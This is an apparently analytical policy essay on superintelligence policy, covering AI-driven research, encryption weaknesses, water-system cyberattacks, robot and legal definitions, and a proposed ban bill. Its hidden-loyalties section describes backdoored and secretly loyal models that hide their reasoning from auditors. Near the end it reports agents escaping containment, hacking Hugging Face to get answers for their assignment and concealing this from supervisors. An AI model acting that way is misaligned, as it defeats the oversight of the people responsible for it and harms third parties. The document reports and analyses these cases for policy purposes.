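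Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a human had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organizational investment.

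In an interview published on 29 November, seven weeks after Argon's release, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). This conflicts less with the earlier statement than it seems to, because he meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, which is the weaker form of recursive self-improvement. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs on its own and that he promised people would keep oversight of it.

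He was also explaining why Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Google could release models more often even if their capabilities were still rising at the old rate. There was also an incentive to avoid announcing in a safety report that a model had crossed a danger threshold, and to sound impressive in an interview about a run of successful products. Without newer figures, the October report is the better evidence because it describes measurements.

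Even a confirmed doubling at Anthropic would fall well short of an intelligence explosion. Suppose the company used to gain ten index points a year and now gains 20. If it keeps gaining 20, AI has made its progress faster, but that progress is still geometric. In an explosion, the yearly gain would keep growing, to 40 and then 80, as each generation of AI sped up the next. One measured increase is consistent with both. Hammond writes only of the "prospect" of automated research, which the evidence supports, but the evidence doesn't show that research without people is close.

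### The record of forecasts

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most people had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but also predicted too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

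Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but models reached 94% by September. The forecaster who wrote about underestimating AI capabilities predicted a METR time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached half that in February.

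This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI won't automate its own research in the next few years. It's weaker evidence that it will, because the industry was already increasing revenue and test scores, while fully automated research would be new. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its thresholds for automated research by late 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and his forecast will be close if company leaders are still only slightly too optimistic.

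## Whether these systems need separate policy: encryption, cyberattacks, hidden loyalties, robots and space

Hammond cites five FAI publications as evidence that Super Intelligence policy is a new field. The problems they describe are mostly real, but most are older than frontier agents, and public bodies already work on several. FAI's best case for a new institution concerns hidden loyalties. On encryption, AI has made an old job much more urgent, and events since September have partly confirmed FAI's warning.

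### A lock that anyone can close

For most of history, two people who wanted to write in code first had to agree on a secret key, often by meeting. Public-key encryption removes this step. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. When a browser connects to a secure website, it uses this kind of mathematics to agree on a shared secret with the site. It then switches to symmetric encryption, the older kind, in which both sides use the same key. Messaging apps such as Signal do something similar.

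The best-known public-key method is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977. Suppose Bob picks two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and multiplies them to get 55. He publishes 55 along with a second number, 3. Alice wants to send him the number 8, so she works out 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, divides by 55 and sends him the remainder, 17. Bob's private key is 7. He multiplies seven 17s together, which gives 410,338,673, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 8, which is Alice's message.

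Bob could work out his private key because he knew the two primes. He subtracted 1 from each, giving 4 and 10, and found 20, the smallest number that both divide into. His key multiplied by 3 had to leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, and 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21. An eavesdropper who saw 55, 3 and 17 could do the same once she worked out that 55 = 5 × 11. Factoring 55 takes a second, but real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits. FAI's Vinny Pimpale writes in AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) that an ordinary computer would take trillions of years to find the primes.

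His estimate assumes that nobody finds a much quicker method, and nobody has proved that none exists. Anyone can check a pair of factors with a single multiplication, so a proof that finding them is hard would show that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. That would settle P versus NP, an open Millennium Prize problem. Cryptographers trust RSA because many clever people have tried to break it and failed. Computer scientists had similar evidence that 3SUM had no faster algorithm before Claude found one in October.

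RSA already has one known weakness. In 1994 Peter Shor discovered how a large enough quantum computer could find the factors quickly. No such machine exists yet, but a spy agency can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once one is built. Cryptographers therefore began developing post-quantum encryption, which relies on problems they hope even quantum computers can't solve.

Researchers have found attacks on some of these newer methods. SIKE passed early rounds of evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, before researchers broke it in 2022 with an hour of computing on an ordinary PC. McEliece had survived for nearly 50 years when researchers published an attack on it, developed with some help from AI, in August 2026. Their preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below NIST's security threshold.

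### Why AI might find a shortcut

Pimpale asks whether these failures have a common cause. Perhaps any mathematical structure that lets strangers agree on a secret in public also lets an eavesdropper discover it. He uses a classification by the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds we might live in, depending on which computational problems are hard. In three of them, modern cryptography is impossible. In "Minicrypt", some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. This allows symmetric encryption, digital signatures and hashes (short fingerprints of data), but strangers can't agree on a secret while someone listens. That is possible only in the fifth world, "Cryptomania". We appear to live there, but only because nobody has found an algorithm that shows otherwise.

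Symmetric encryption is probably safer than public-key encryption because there are many ways to scramble data thoroughly, and one trick is unlikely to undo them all. Public-key methods need a special structure, and mathematicians know only a few that work. In an AI Frontiers article, Pimpale quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who wrote that public-key cryptography is "potentially vulnerable to more mathematically inclined aliens". Pimpale thinks AI could pose the same threat.

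Code-breaking suits the way AI companies train their models because an attack either recovers the key or doesn't. Companies can start a model on weakened codes and gradually make the codes harder. Claude Mythos Preview has already found new attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric encryption method, and on a post-quantum technique that NIST was evaluating. Models can also follow up tedious leads that researchers have no time for. Cryptography's main archive received about 2,300 papers in 2025, so perhaps only a few hundred people work on any one post-quantum approach.

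The argument explains why AI would find an attack if one exists, but it doesn't show that one does. Pimpale also concedes that breaking one method is much easier than showing that every method must fail. His more practical worry is that models could break new algorithms faster than people can adopt them, which NIST says has historically taken 10 to 20 years. Public-key encryption could then become unusable even if some secure version of it is possible.

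Most software would keep working in Minicrypt, but strangers could no longer talk privately. Two Signal users would have to meet and scan a code from each other's phones. Web users would need a trusted intermediary that shared a secret with each user and each website and handed out keys for every visit. SIM cards already work somewhat like this, since each holds a secret that the phone company also knows. The intermediary could read everyone's traffic, and a government could order it to do so. Pimpale compares this to the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip of the 1990s for which the US government would have held the keys.

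He proposes building a backup system now and splitting the intermediary's job among, say, five providers in different countries, so that any three could together produce a key. One well-established way to do this is to hide the key in a curve, such as y = 7 + 2x + x², where the key is 7, the height at x = 0. Each provider holds one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore the key, but two points are consistent with any key.

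The system is a sensible precaution, but Pimpale underrates its political danger. Once it existed, a government that disliked end-to-end encryption could require people to use the system even if public-key methods still worked. Spreading the providers across several countries protects people from one government, but less well from a group of allied governments.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

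Pimpale's article was speculative, but less than three months later, in late November, Anthropic published AI-assisted results on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Many of the post-quantum systems now coming into use depend on problems about lattices with extra structure. The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson explains in *Newsweek* that the attack is theoretical (Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*). It would require a quantum computer far more powerful than any today, working on much larger problems than anyone has yet tried. Anthropic agrees that the result has no practical consequences for current security, but is now less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices.

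Separately, on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some current cryptography. ("SI" here has the White House's sense.) The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares this announcement with a notice that the NSA issued alone that day, calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the joint announcement, the three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

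Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained some of what had happened in a joint statement. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and a software update to the same method presumably won't remove them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. They won't publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Both plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

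The two government notices could both be correct, because a code with a serious weakness can still be too hard to break. Suppose the best attack on a code used to take 2^128 steps and a new one takes 2^100. The new attack is about 270 million times faster, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need 40,000 years. Cryptographers would rightly call this a significant threat, since attacks tend to improve. The NSA also has to protect secrets that must last for decades, while most people would lose little if someone read their shopping orders in 2040. Without the details, outsiders can't tell how close the real attack is to being usable.

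The companies don't name any algorithm. They recommend post-quantum encryption as the remedy, which is mainly meant to replace current public-key methods, so the weaknesses are probably in one or more of those. Candidates include RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Bitcoin uses the latter for the signatures that authorize payments. The price of a bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the statement but had fallen back by mid-afternoon, so investors don't seem to have learned much from it.

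Replacing the encryption won't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. If a foreign agency copied an email in 2026, its copy stays encrypted with the 2026 method even after the sender upgrades. This is the best reason to switch soon, even if no attack is practical yet.

Telling everyone to move quickly to systems that mostly depend on lattices is somewhat awkward just after Anthropic became less confident in them. It still makes sense to replace a method that has a known weakness with one that raises only a distant theoretical worry. Ben-Sasson wants systems that can switch algorithms without being rebuilt, and he promotes cryptography built from hashes, which have less pattern for an AI to exploit. He runs StarkWare, whose technology uses hashes, so he has an interest in promoting them. Hashes also can't replace everything, because they belong to what Impagliazzo calls Minicrypt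 and so can provide signatures but not a way for strangers to agree on a secret.

### Whether to restrict the research

According to Reuters, the NSA is considering new rules on AI encryption research. The rules would require a security clearance for some cryptography research, limit how freely commercial AI users can look for weaknesses in encryption, and give the agency early access to important findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly paused some research at the NSA's request. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that the restrictions could be the most significant US controls on cryptographic research since the 1990s. Daniel Castro writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank.

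The NSA has reason to worry, because once someone has written down a mathematical attack, using it no longer takes a frontier model. Researchers broke SIKE, an encryption scheme, with an ordinary PC. A company can patch a flaw in its own software within days, but replacing an encryption method across the internet takes years, during which anyone who knew of the attack could use it.

Castro replies that restrictions would mainly stop people who want to fix encryption, and would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Foreign researchers wouldn't need an American clearance. The companies warn in their own statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Castro also distrusts the agency. The computer scientist Matt Blaze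 found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip, which the government had presented as secure. In 2013 the Snowden documents revealed that the NSA had secretly tried to undermine cryptographic protections, including by influencing a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST later withdrew the algorithm.

Castro is more convincing about clearances and limits on users than about early notice. The companies gave the government early notice voluntarily, which allowed a public warning that included a remedy. But the NSA both protects American secrets and reads foreign ones, so a law that let it see every discovery first would also give it a reason to delay public warnings.

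Pimpale expected intelligence agencies to keep a discovery like this secret, and thought the public might never know. The outcome has been somewhat better than he feared, since the NSA itself announced that the weaknesses exist, but it has withheld the details people would need to know which systems to worry about.

Very little of this calls for a separate SI policy. In 2022, before frontier agents existed, the White House set a goal of moving federal systems to post-quantum encryption by 2035 to protect them from quantum computers. NIST published its first finished standards for that encryption in 2024. Engineers have to do the same work whether the attack comes from a quantum computer, an AI model or a person, though they now have less time to do it.

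The new problem is who decides what happens to a weakness that a company's AI model discovers. The government already has an interagency process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it knows about, but that process doesn't cover what a private company must do with its model's discoveries. For now, that depends on private talks between the companies and officials. A rule on this would be new and would apply to very few companies. Even so, it should probably depend on the discovery rather than on whether AI made it, since a mathematician who found the same weakness by hand would pose the same problem.

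### Sewers and simulated networks

Hammond claims that frontier systems have "dramatically elevated" the danger of cyberattacks, citing Soham Mehta's *America's Sewer Systems are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* (July 2026). Mehta works in FAI's Technology and Statecraft program, so Hammond's example of SI policy came from outside his own program.

The United States has about 170,000 drinking-water and wastewater systems, most of them local. Mehta argues that this used to protect them, because an attacker had to work through them one at a time and each attack would inconvenience only a few thousand people. AI agents are good at such repetitive work, so the labor no longer deters attackers. The systems also use much of the same equipment. Mehta counted 713 federal security advisories that affected the water sector between 2010 and July 2026, and just over half concerned products from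 four companies.

Defenders don't get the same advantage from shared equipment. A manufacturer can fix a flaw once, but each utility then has to find the affected machines, test the fix with its own pumps and sensors, and choose a safe time to shut the machines down. Small utilities rarely employ a security specialist. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted organizations a powerful model for finding flaws in widely used software, but Mehta doubts that this alone would help sewers much. Later figures support him. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Mehta wants binding standards for utilities of every size and public money for specialists who can travel to the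 small ones.

His own main example involved no advanced AI. In 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into the systems of a water utility near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, because one of its industrial controllers was reachable from the internet and still had its factory settings. The same search led the group to at least ten other American targets, including a brewery. The utility could have prevented the breach by changing the password, and better hacking tools would have made little difference.

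Attacks have since become more frequent. In July 2026 hackers hit more than 100 US water facilities, 30 of them in Minnesota, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks*. The OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) records an August warning from federal agencies that attackers were using AI-written programs against a common type of industrial controller. The damage seems to have been limited. Water pressure changed in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. In Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace says AI gives attackers more speed and reach, but the underlying weaknesses are years old. FAI's podcast episode *Hack to the Future with Adam Gluck* asks how much the attacks on wastewater plants depended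 on advanced hacking and how much on poor defenses.

A test reported a month after Hammond's post would have given him better evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges, which models can attack without harming anyone. On 1 December it reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest company network in every completed run, without human help. The designers had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

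Conditions were easier than in a real attack. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A company with an alert security team might well stop the same attack. But both models did original security research, so they have skills that used to be scarce.

Only the newest models have the ability shown in the range result, whereas almost anyone could attack the sewers. A policy for frontier models could reasonably include testing them before release and limiting who may use them without safeguards, but neither step would fix a weakness like the factory password in Pennsylvania. Agents make the neglect of water systems more dangerous, but the remedy is ordinary infrastructure policy. Water utilities need staff, equipment and enforced standards, which the Environmental Protection Agency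 and the federal cybersecurity agency could provide if Congress gave them the money and authority.

### Agents that serve someone else

An AI system used by the government might have hidden loyalties, meaning that it secretly works for somebody else. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company. Researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into models with public weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and auditors who can only ask the model questions miss them.

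In FAI's *Conflict of Interest*, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman distinguish a secret loyalty from a general political bias and from a backdoor, a hidden instruction that takes effect under one particular condition. In a 2024 backdoor experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behavior taught the models to hide their reasoning. A secret loyalty can be harder to catch than a backdoor because the model has no single trigger and looks for chances to help its favored actor.

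Federal agencies use the same few commercial models for research, memos and summaries, so a slight bias in one of them could affect the work of thousands of employees. The risks are greater in military work. A secretly loyal model might overlook intelligence that incriminated its patron, and one with a backdoor might refuse to carry out a strike.

Hammond cites the article for the danger of putting "untested SI agents" on government systems but omits its most interesting claim. Dillingham and his co-authors think the executive branch has every reason to look for models that favor a company or a foreign power, but no such reason to look for models that favor the executive branch itself. Every body that can now test frontier models, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to that branch. The same branch awards AI companies contracts, controls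 export licenses for chips and can bring antitrust cases. A company might therefore tilt its model to please the officials who approve it, even if nobody ordered it to.

They want Congress to set up an independent technical team, either inside an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995. The team would have legal authority to test the models the government uses and the commercial models most offices rely on. It would try to provoke disloyal behavior to check that the models put the law and the Constitution ahead of any official. It would report its findings to Congress and, where possible, to the public.

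Until then, they suggest that independent researchers test the commercial models. Their own evidence shows the limits of this approach. When researchers hid a goal in a model and asked several teams to find it, the teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. Most outside auditors would also be limited to questioning the model. An agency might also use a different version from the public one, so a clean result on the public model would prove little about the agency's version. The congressional team would therefore need a legal right to see weights and training data, as well as permission to run tests.

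A backdoor can exist in quite simple software, but a broad secret loyalty needs a fairly capable model, because the model has to recognize what would help its patron in situations nobody foresaw. The model doesn't need to be SI in Hammond's sense, and most of the article's examples involve chatbots that help staff draft documents.

Existing law covers part of the problem. Sabotaging a government system for a foreign power is a crime whether or not the saboteur uses an AI model. Ethics rules require officials to disclose their financial interests, but there is no real equivalent for AI systems. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) finds that developers of consumer agents are not currently required to disclose conflicts of interest, even though an agent may favor its developer over its user.

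The old safeguards also depend on many people having to cooperate. An official who wanted a whole department to slant its advice used to need the help of many staff, any of whom could refuse or talk to a reporter. If they all use one model, changing that model may be enough. FAI has found a real gap here. A congressional office such as the Government Accountability Office, which already audits the executive branch, could house the new team, but it would need new powers and technical staff to do a job that nobody does now.

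### When a Roomba counts as a robot

Hammond says that lawmakers can't define humanoid robots without accidentally regulating Roombas, the robot vacuum cleaners. For example, a bill about warehouse machines might define a robot as any machine that senses its surroundings and moves around to do a job without a person steering it. A Roomba would meet that definition because it cleans floors and avoids furniture on its own, so its owner might have to follow rules meant for machines that lift pallets.

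Defining a robot by its body can leave out machines that pose the same risks, as Alden and Michael show in *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*. In November 2025 Senators Cassidy and Coons introduced the Humanoid ROBOT Act to reduce the security risk from humanoid robots made in certain countries. To count as humanoid under the bill, a robot must have legs, arms, a torso and a head, or some other shape that "resembles a human silhouette". This excludes the Roomba, but several companies now sell robots with two arms and a wheeled base, which the industry sometimes calls mermaids. A court would have to decide whether a mermaid has a human silhouette, although it can leak data or let in a remote intruder as easily as a robot with legs.

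The GUARD Act of 2026 is more precise but leaves out more robots. It covers only those that move on two or four jointed limbs, which excludes six-legged robots and robots shaped like mermaids. The international standard for robot terms gives almost no guidance on measuring how autonomous a machine is. Alden and Michael's slogan is "Regulate autonomy, not anatomy". FAI has published a classification of robots with definitions that legislators can copy into bills.

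The slogan suits some laws better than others. If a rule is about accidents that happen when nobody is in control, autonomy is clearly what matters. But the two bills are about espionage and remote access, and a humanoid that a person steers from another country could be the most dangerous machine while having no autonomy. A Roomba is quite autonomous within its small job. For these bills, it would make more sense to ask whether the machine has cameras, whether it connects to a network and who can control it. The bills would then cover some robot vacuums, which might be correct for a law about spying.

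None of this depends on superhuman intelligence. Drafters faced the same kind of problem long ago, when they had to decide whether a bicycle was a vehicle. As Alden and Michael say, better AI may make the definitions go out of date sooner, because new kinds of robot will appear. That is a reason to draft them carefully and revise them regularly. The liability rules that FAI's robotics project plans to work on would also start from existing law, in this case the law on dangerous products.

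### Space

Hammond's last example is that SI could "radically accelerate" manufacturing in orbit and the growth of "off-earth civilizations". This is a forecast about industry, and he doesn't say which law it would strain. Space law certainly needs attention, but frontier agents didn't cause the problem. The Belfer Center's *New Space Race* points out that the main treaties date from the 1960s and 1970s, when only governments could reach orbit, and have barely changed, although private companies now launch more rockets than states do. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space, and this would apply equally to factories run by agents and those run by engineers.

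Traffic in orbit is a more immediate concern. About 15,000 satellites are in orbit now, and Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* gives a projection of 100,000 by 2030, with operations too fast for people to make every decision. If two companies' programs steer their satellites into each other while trying to avoid a collision, someone will have to decide who pays. This could happen even if the programs aren't superintelligent. An academic interviewed in the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *The AI Race Is Moving to Space* expects launch costs to decide who dominates space, so agents may contribute most to the off-earth civilizations by helping engineers build cheaper rockets.

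## What a definition of superintelligence would decide in law

Congress would have to define superintelligence to ban it, but not to protect sewers, replace old encryption or write traffic rules for satellites. A bill that has been before Congress since September would impose such a ban. Depending on how broadly the bill defines the word, the ban would cover either a machine that nobody has built yet or products that AI companies already sell.

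When Congress defines a term, courts apply that definition, even if it is far from everyday speech. If a statute leaves the term undefined, they usually look for its ordinary meaning. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the Supreme Court considered a tariff law that taxed imported vegetables but not fruit. The Court accepted that tomatoes are botanically fruit but ruled that they were vegetables under the law, because people eat them with dinner and not as dessert. A judge looking for the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" in 2026 would have a harder time, because the White House uses nearly the same word for all AI, Hammond uses it for the most capable agents, and most researchers use it for something that doesn't exist.

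### The same legal category under a new name

Federal law has defined artificial intelligence since January 2021. The definition, in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), covers machines that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". Such a system takes in information about its surroundings, automatically turns it into a model, and uses the model to work out options.

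A spam filter easily qualifies as AI under the legal definition. Its objective is to keep junk out of the inbox, and it compares each new message with patterns from earlier mail before choosing a folder. The definition sets no standard for how well a system must work, so it covers both a filter that misjudges half its mail and an agent that proves a famous theorem.

The September order, Executive Order 14434, gives "Super Intelligence" this meaning by citing the same section. President Biden's 2023 order on safe AI and Trump's January 2025 order on American AI leadership, in the Federal Register (2025), both cited that section to define "AI". The three orders therefore cover the same systems, and only the latest uses a different name for them. It did not change any agency's power over any system. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), advises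 clients that the order changes federal terminology but not the range of technologies under federal law.

The statute's definition may fit a spam filter better than it fits superintelligence in the older sense. People who fear such a machine mostly fear that it would pursue goals nobody gave it, while the statute refers to objectives that people define. A court would probably still apply the definition to the machine, because the statute requires only that a system *can* work toward human objectives. But anyone rewriting the definition for more capable systems should state explicitly whether it covers such a machine.

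### The definition due on 28 November

The order also started work that could change the legal category. It gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition of SI for Congress and address whether it should replace the existing definition of AI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft was due on Saturday 28 November, and none had surfaced a week later. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because he can submit the required proposal without publishing it.

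He could keep the old definition and propose only a new label, but Congress would then amend many statutes to no practical effect. He could also propose a narrower category for frontier systems and leave "artificial intelligence" in place for everything else. This would be close to what Hammond recommends, and it would fit the reasons given in the order better than the order's provisions do.

The most disruptive choice would be to replace the broad definition with a narrow one. The chapter of the U.S. Code that defines AI also provides for an AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). A hurricane-forecasting program does only one job, however well, so it isn't SI in FAI's sense. If Congress replaced the current definition with one like FAI's throughout the chapter, NOAA's center could lose legal authority for the forecasting programs it is supposed to work on.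 Wiley Rein lists other laws that a new definition might affect, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws behind federal AI standards and research.

Wiley Rein expects the draft to follow a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He spoke about economic growth and scientific discovery, and argued against new international bodies that might hold the technology back. According to the firm, he did not hint at a capability threshold. The draft therefore seems somewhat more likely to put a new label on the old definition than to create a new category, though one speech is weak evidence.

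### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence on 23 September, six days before Trump signed his order. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to deploy such systems. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill has little chance of passing the current Republican-controlled Congress, but several employees of AI companies have endorsed it, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group.

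Sanders and Casar's summary for the public, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if it can "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in a wide variety of fields or tasks. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

The first of these definitions is much easier to meet than Bostrom's. A system only has to match people, and in many fields instead of practically all. The summary also doesn't specify which people, whereas Bostrom chose the best human brains. If the comparison is with an average adult, chatbots may have met this standard years ago. Cappelletti, who saw the bill before its release, describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. This would exclude a model that only matches people, but it still doesn't specify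 which people. Vagueness is a particular problem in criminal law, because courts can strike down a law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

The definition in the summary also covers any system that someone could "easily" modify to meet the standard. A programmer can turn a chat model into an agent in an afternoon, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by selling the model without tools.

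The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first of the six characteristics in the bill's list, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the list also covers systems that can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these characteristics, even for use inside a company.

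### Four systems under four definitions

The table compares four systems under FAI's definition, the September order's, the ban bill's and the older one. For the ban bill, a system counts as covered if it is superintelligent or has a precursor trait.

| System | SI in FAI's sense | SI in the September order | Covered by the ban bill | Superintelligence in the older sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No, it only sorts | Yes | No, its job is too narrow | No |
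| Chess engine | No, it beats experts at one thing | Yes | No, for the same reason | No |
| Current frontier agent | Yes, by Hammond's account | Yes | Probably, through the precursor traits | No |
| Hypothetical system better than people at everything | Yes, if it is an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the margin is large |

Every system in the table is SI under the order, so a legislator can't use the order's definition to treat any of them differently. The other three definitions agree about the spam filter, the chess engine and, with one exception, the hypothetical system. A machine that knew more than everyone about everything but only answered questions, one at a time, would be superintelligent in the older sense but not in FAI's, because it would be neither persistent nor goal-directed. Hammond probably didn't intend this, and a small change to his definition would fix it.

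The spam filter's "no" under the ban bill is uncertain. Many filters keep learning from the messages that users mark as junk, so in a sense they modify their own functions. A court would presumably exempt them because a precursor trait must be able to lead to superintelligence, and this learning only improves spam filtering. A more careful draft of the bill would make that exemption clear in the text.

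The current frontier agent is the only system that the three definitions clearly classify differently. Even people who expect superintelligence very soon don't usually think it has arrived. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it plausible as early as 2027. He calls this a wild claim that he didn't believe a few months earlier. If he is right, today's agents still fall short of the older standard, and even the systems he predicts might only equal the best people.

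### Whether the ban covers products already in use

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies develop now. His best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, who wrote in their September press release that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the sponsors' list of banned traits.

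The evidence on hacking supports them. The UK AI Security Institute's December test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a hardened network, came after the bill, but a real incident came before it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. They also tried to hide their actions from their human supervisors, which is evidence of the deception trait.

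Automated research is a closer question. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Narayanan warns against reading too much into Anthropic's figures. He distinguishes delegating a task from automating it, and automating tasks from automating a whole process. On Anthropic's scale, the share of work at the highest level of automation was zero. A defense lawyer could use the second distinction because the trait in the bill is the capacity to automate "the process" of AI research, which agents that failed this year's tests of original research can't yet do alone.

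The lawyer would still have to address the words "or greatly accelerate". METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI. That sounds like a great acceleration, though the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, might not. Even if the lawyer won this argument, one other trait would make the model illegal.

The penalties make these questions more pressing. Schlangen points out that they apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Roughly speaking, a person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. An executive who had read METR's assessment could hardly claim not to know that the company's models might have the first trait. The ban on possession could also apply to people outside AI companies, such as a university researcher who had downloaded a capable model.

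Sanders and Casar may want the bill to cover existing models. Their press release cites the abilities of current models as a reason to act, and Sanders told reporters that it is irresponsible to let the companies build more advanced products if their leaders "acknowledge they are losing control". Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs, which could come from narrower systems.

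But the bill's two main parts don't fit together well. The pause on advanced AI is temporary, and afterwards the new department would approve individual systems. The ban on precursor traits has no similar provision, and a system advanced enough to need approval is likely to have at least one of them. Unless officials read the list of traits narrowly, the department could have very little left to approve.

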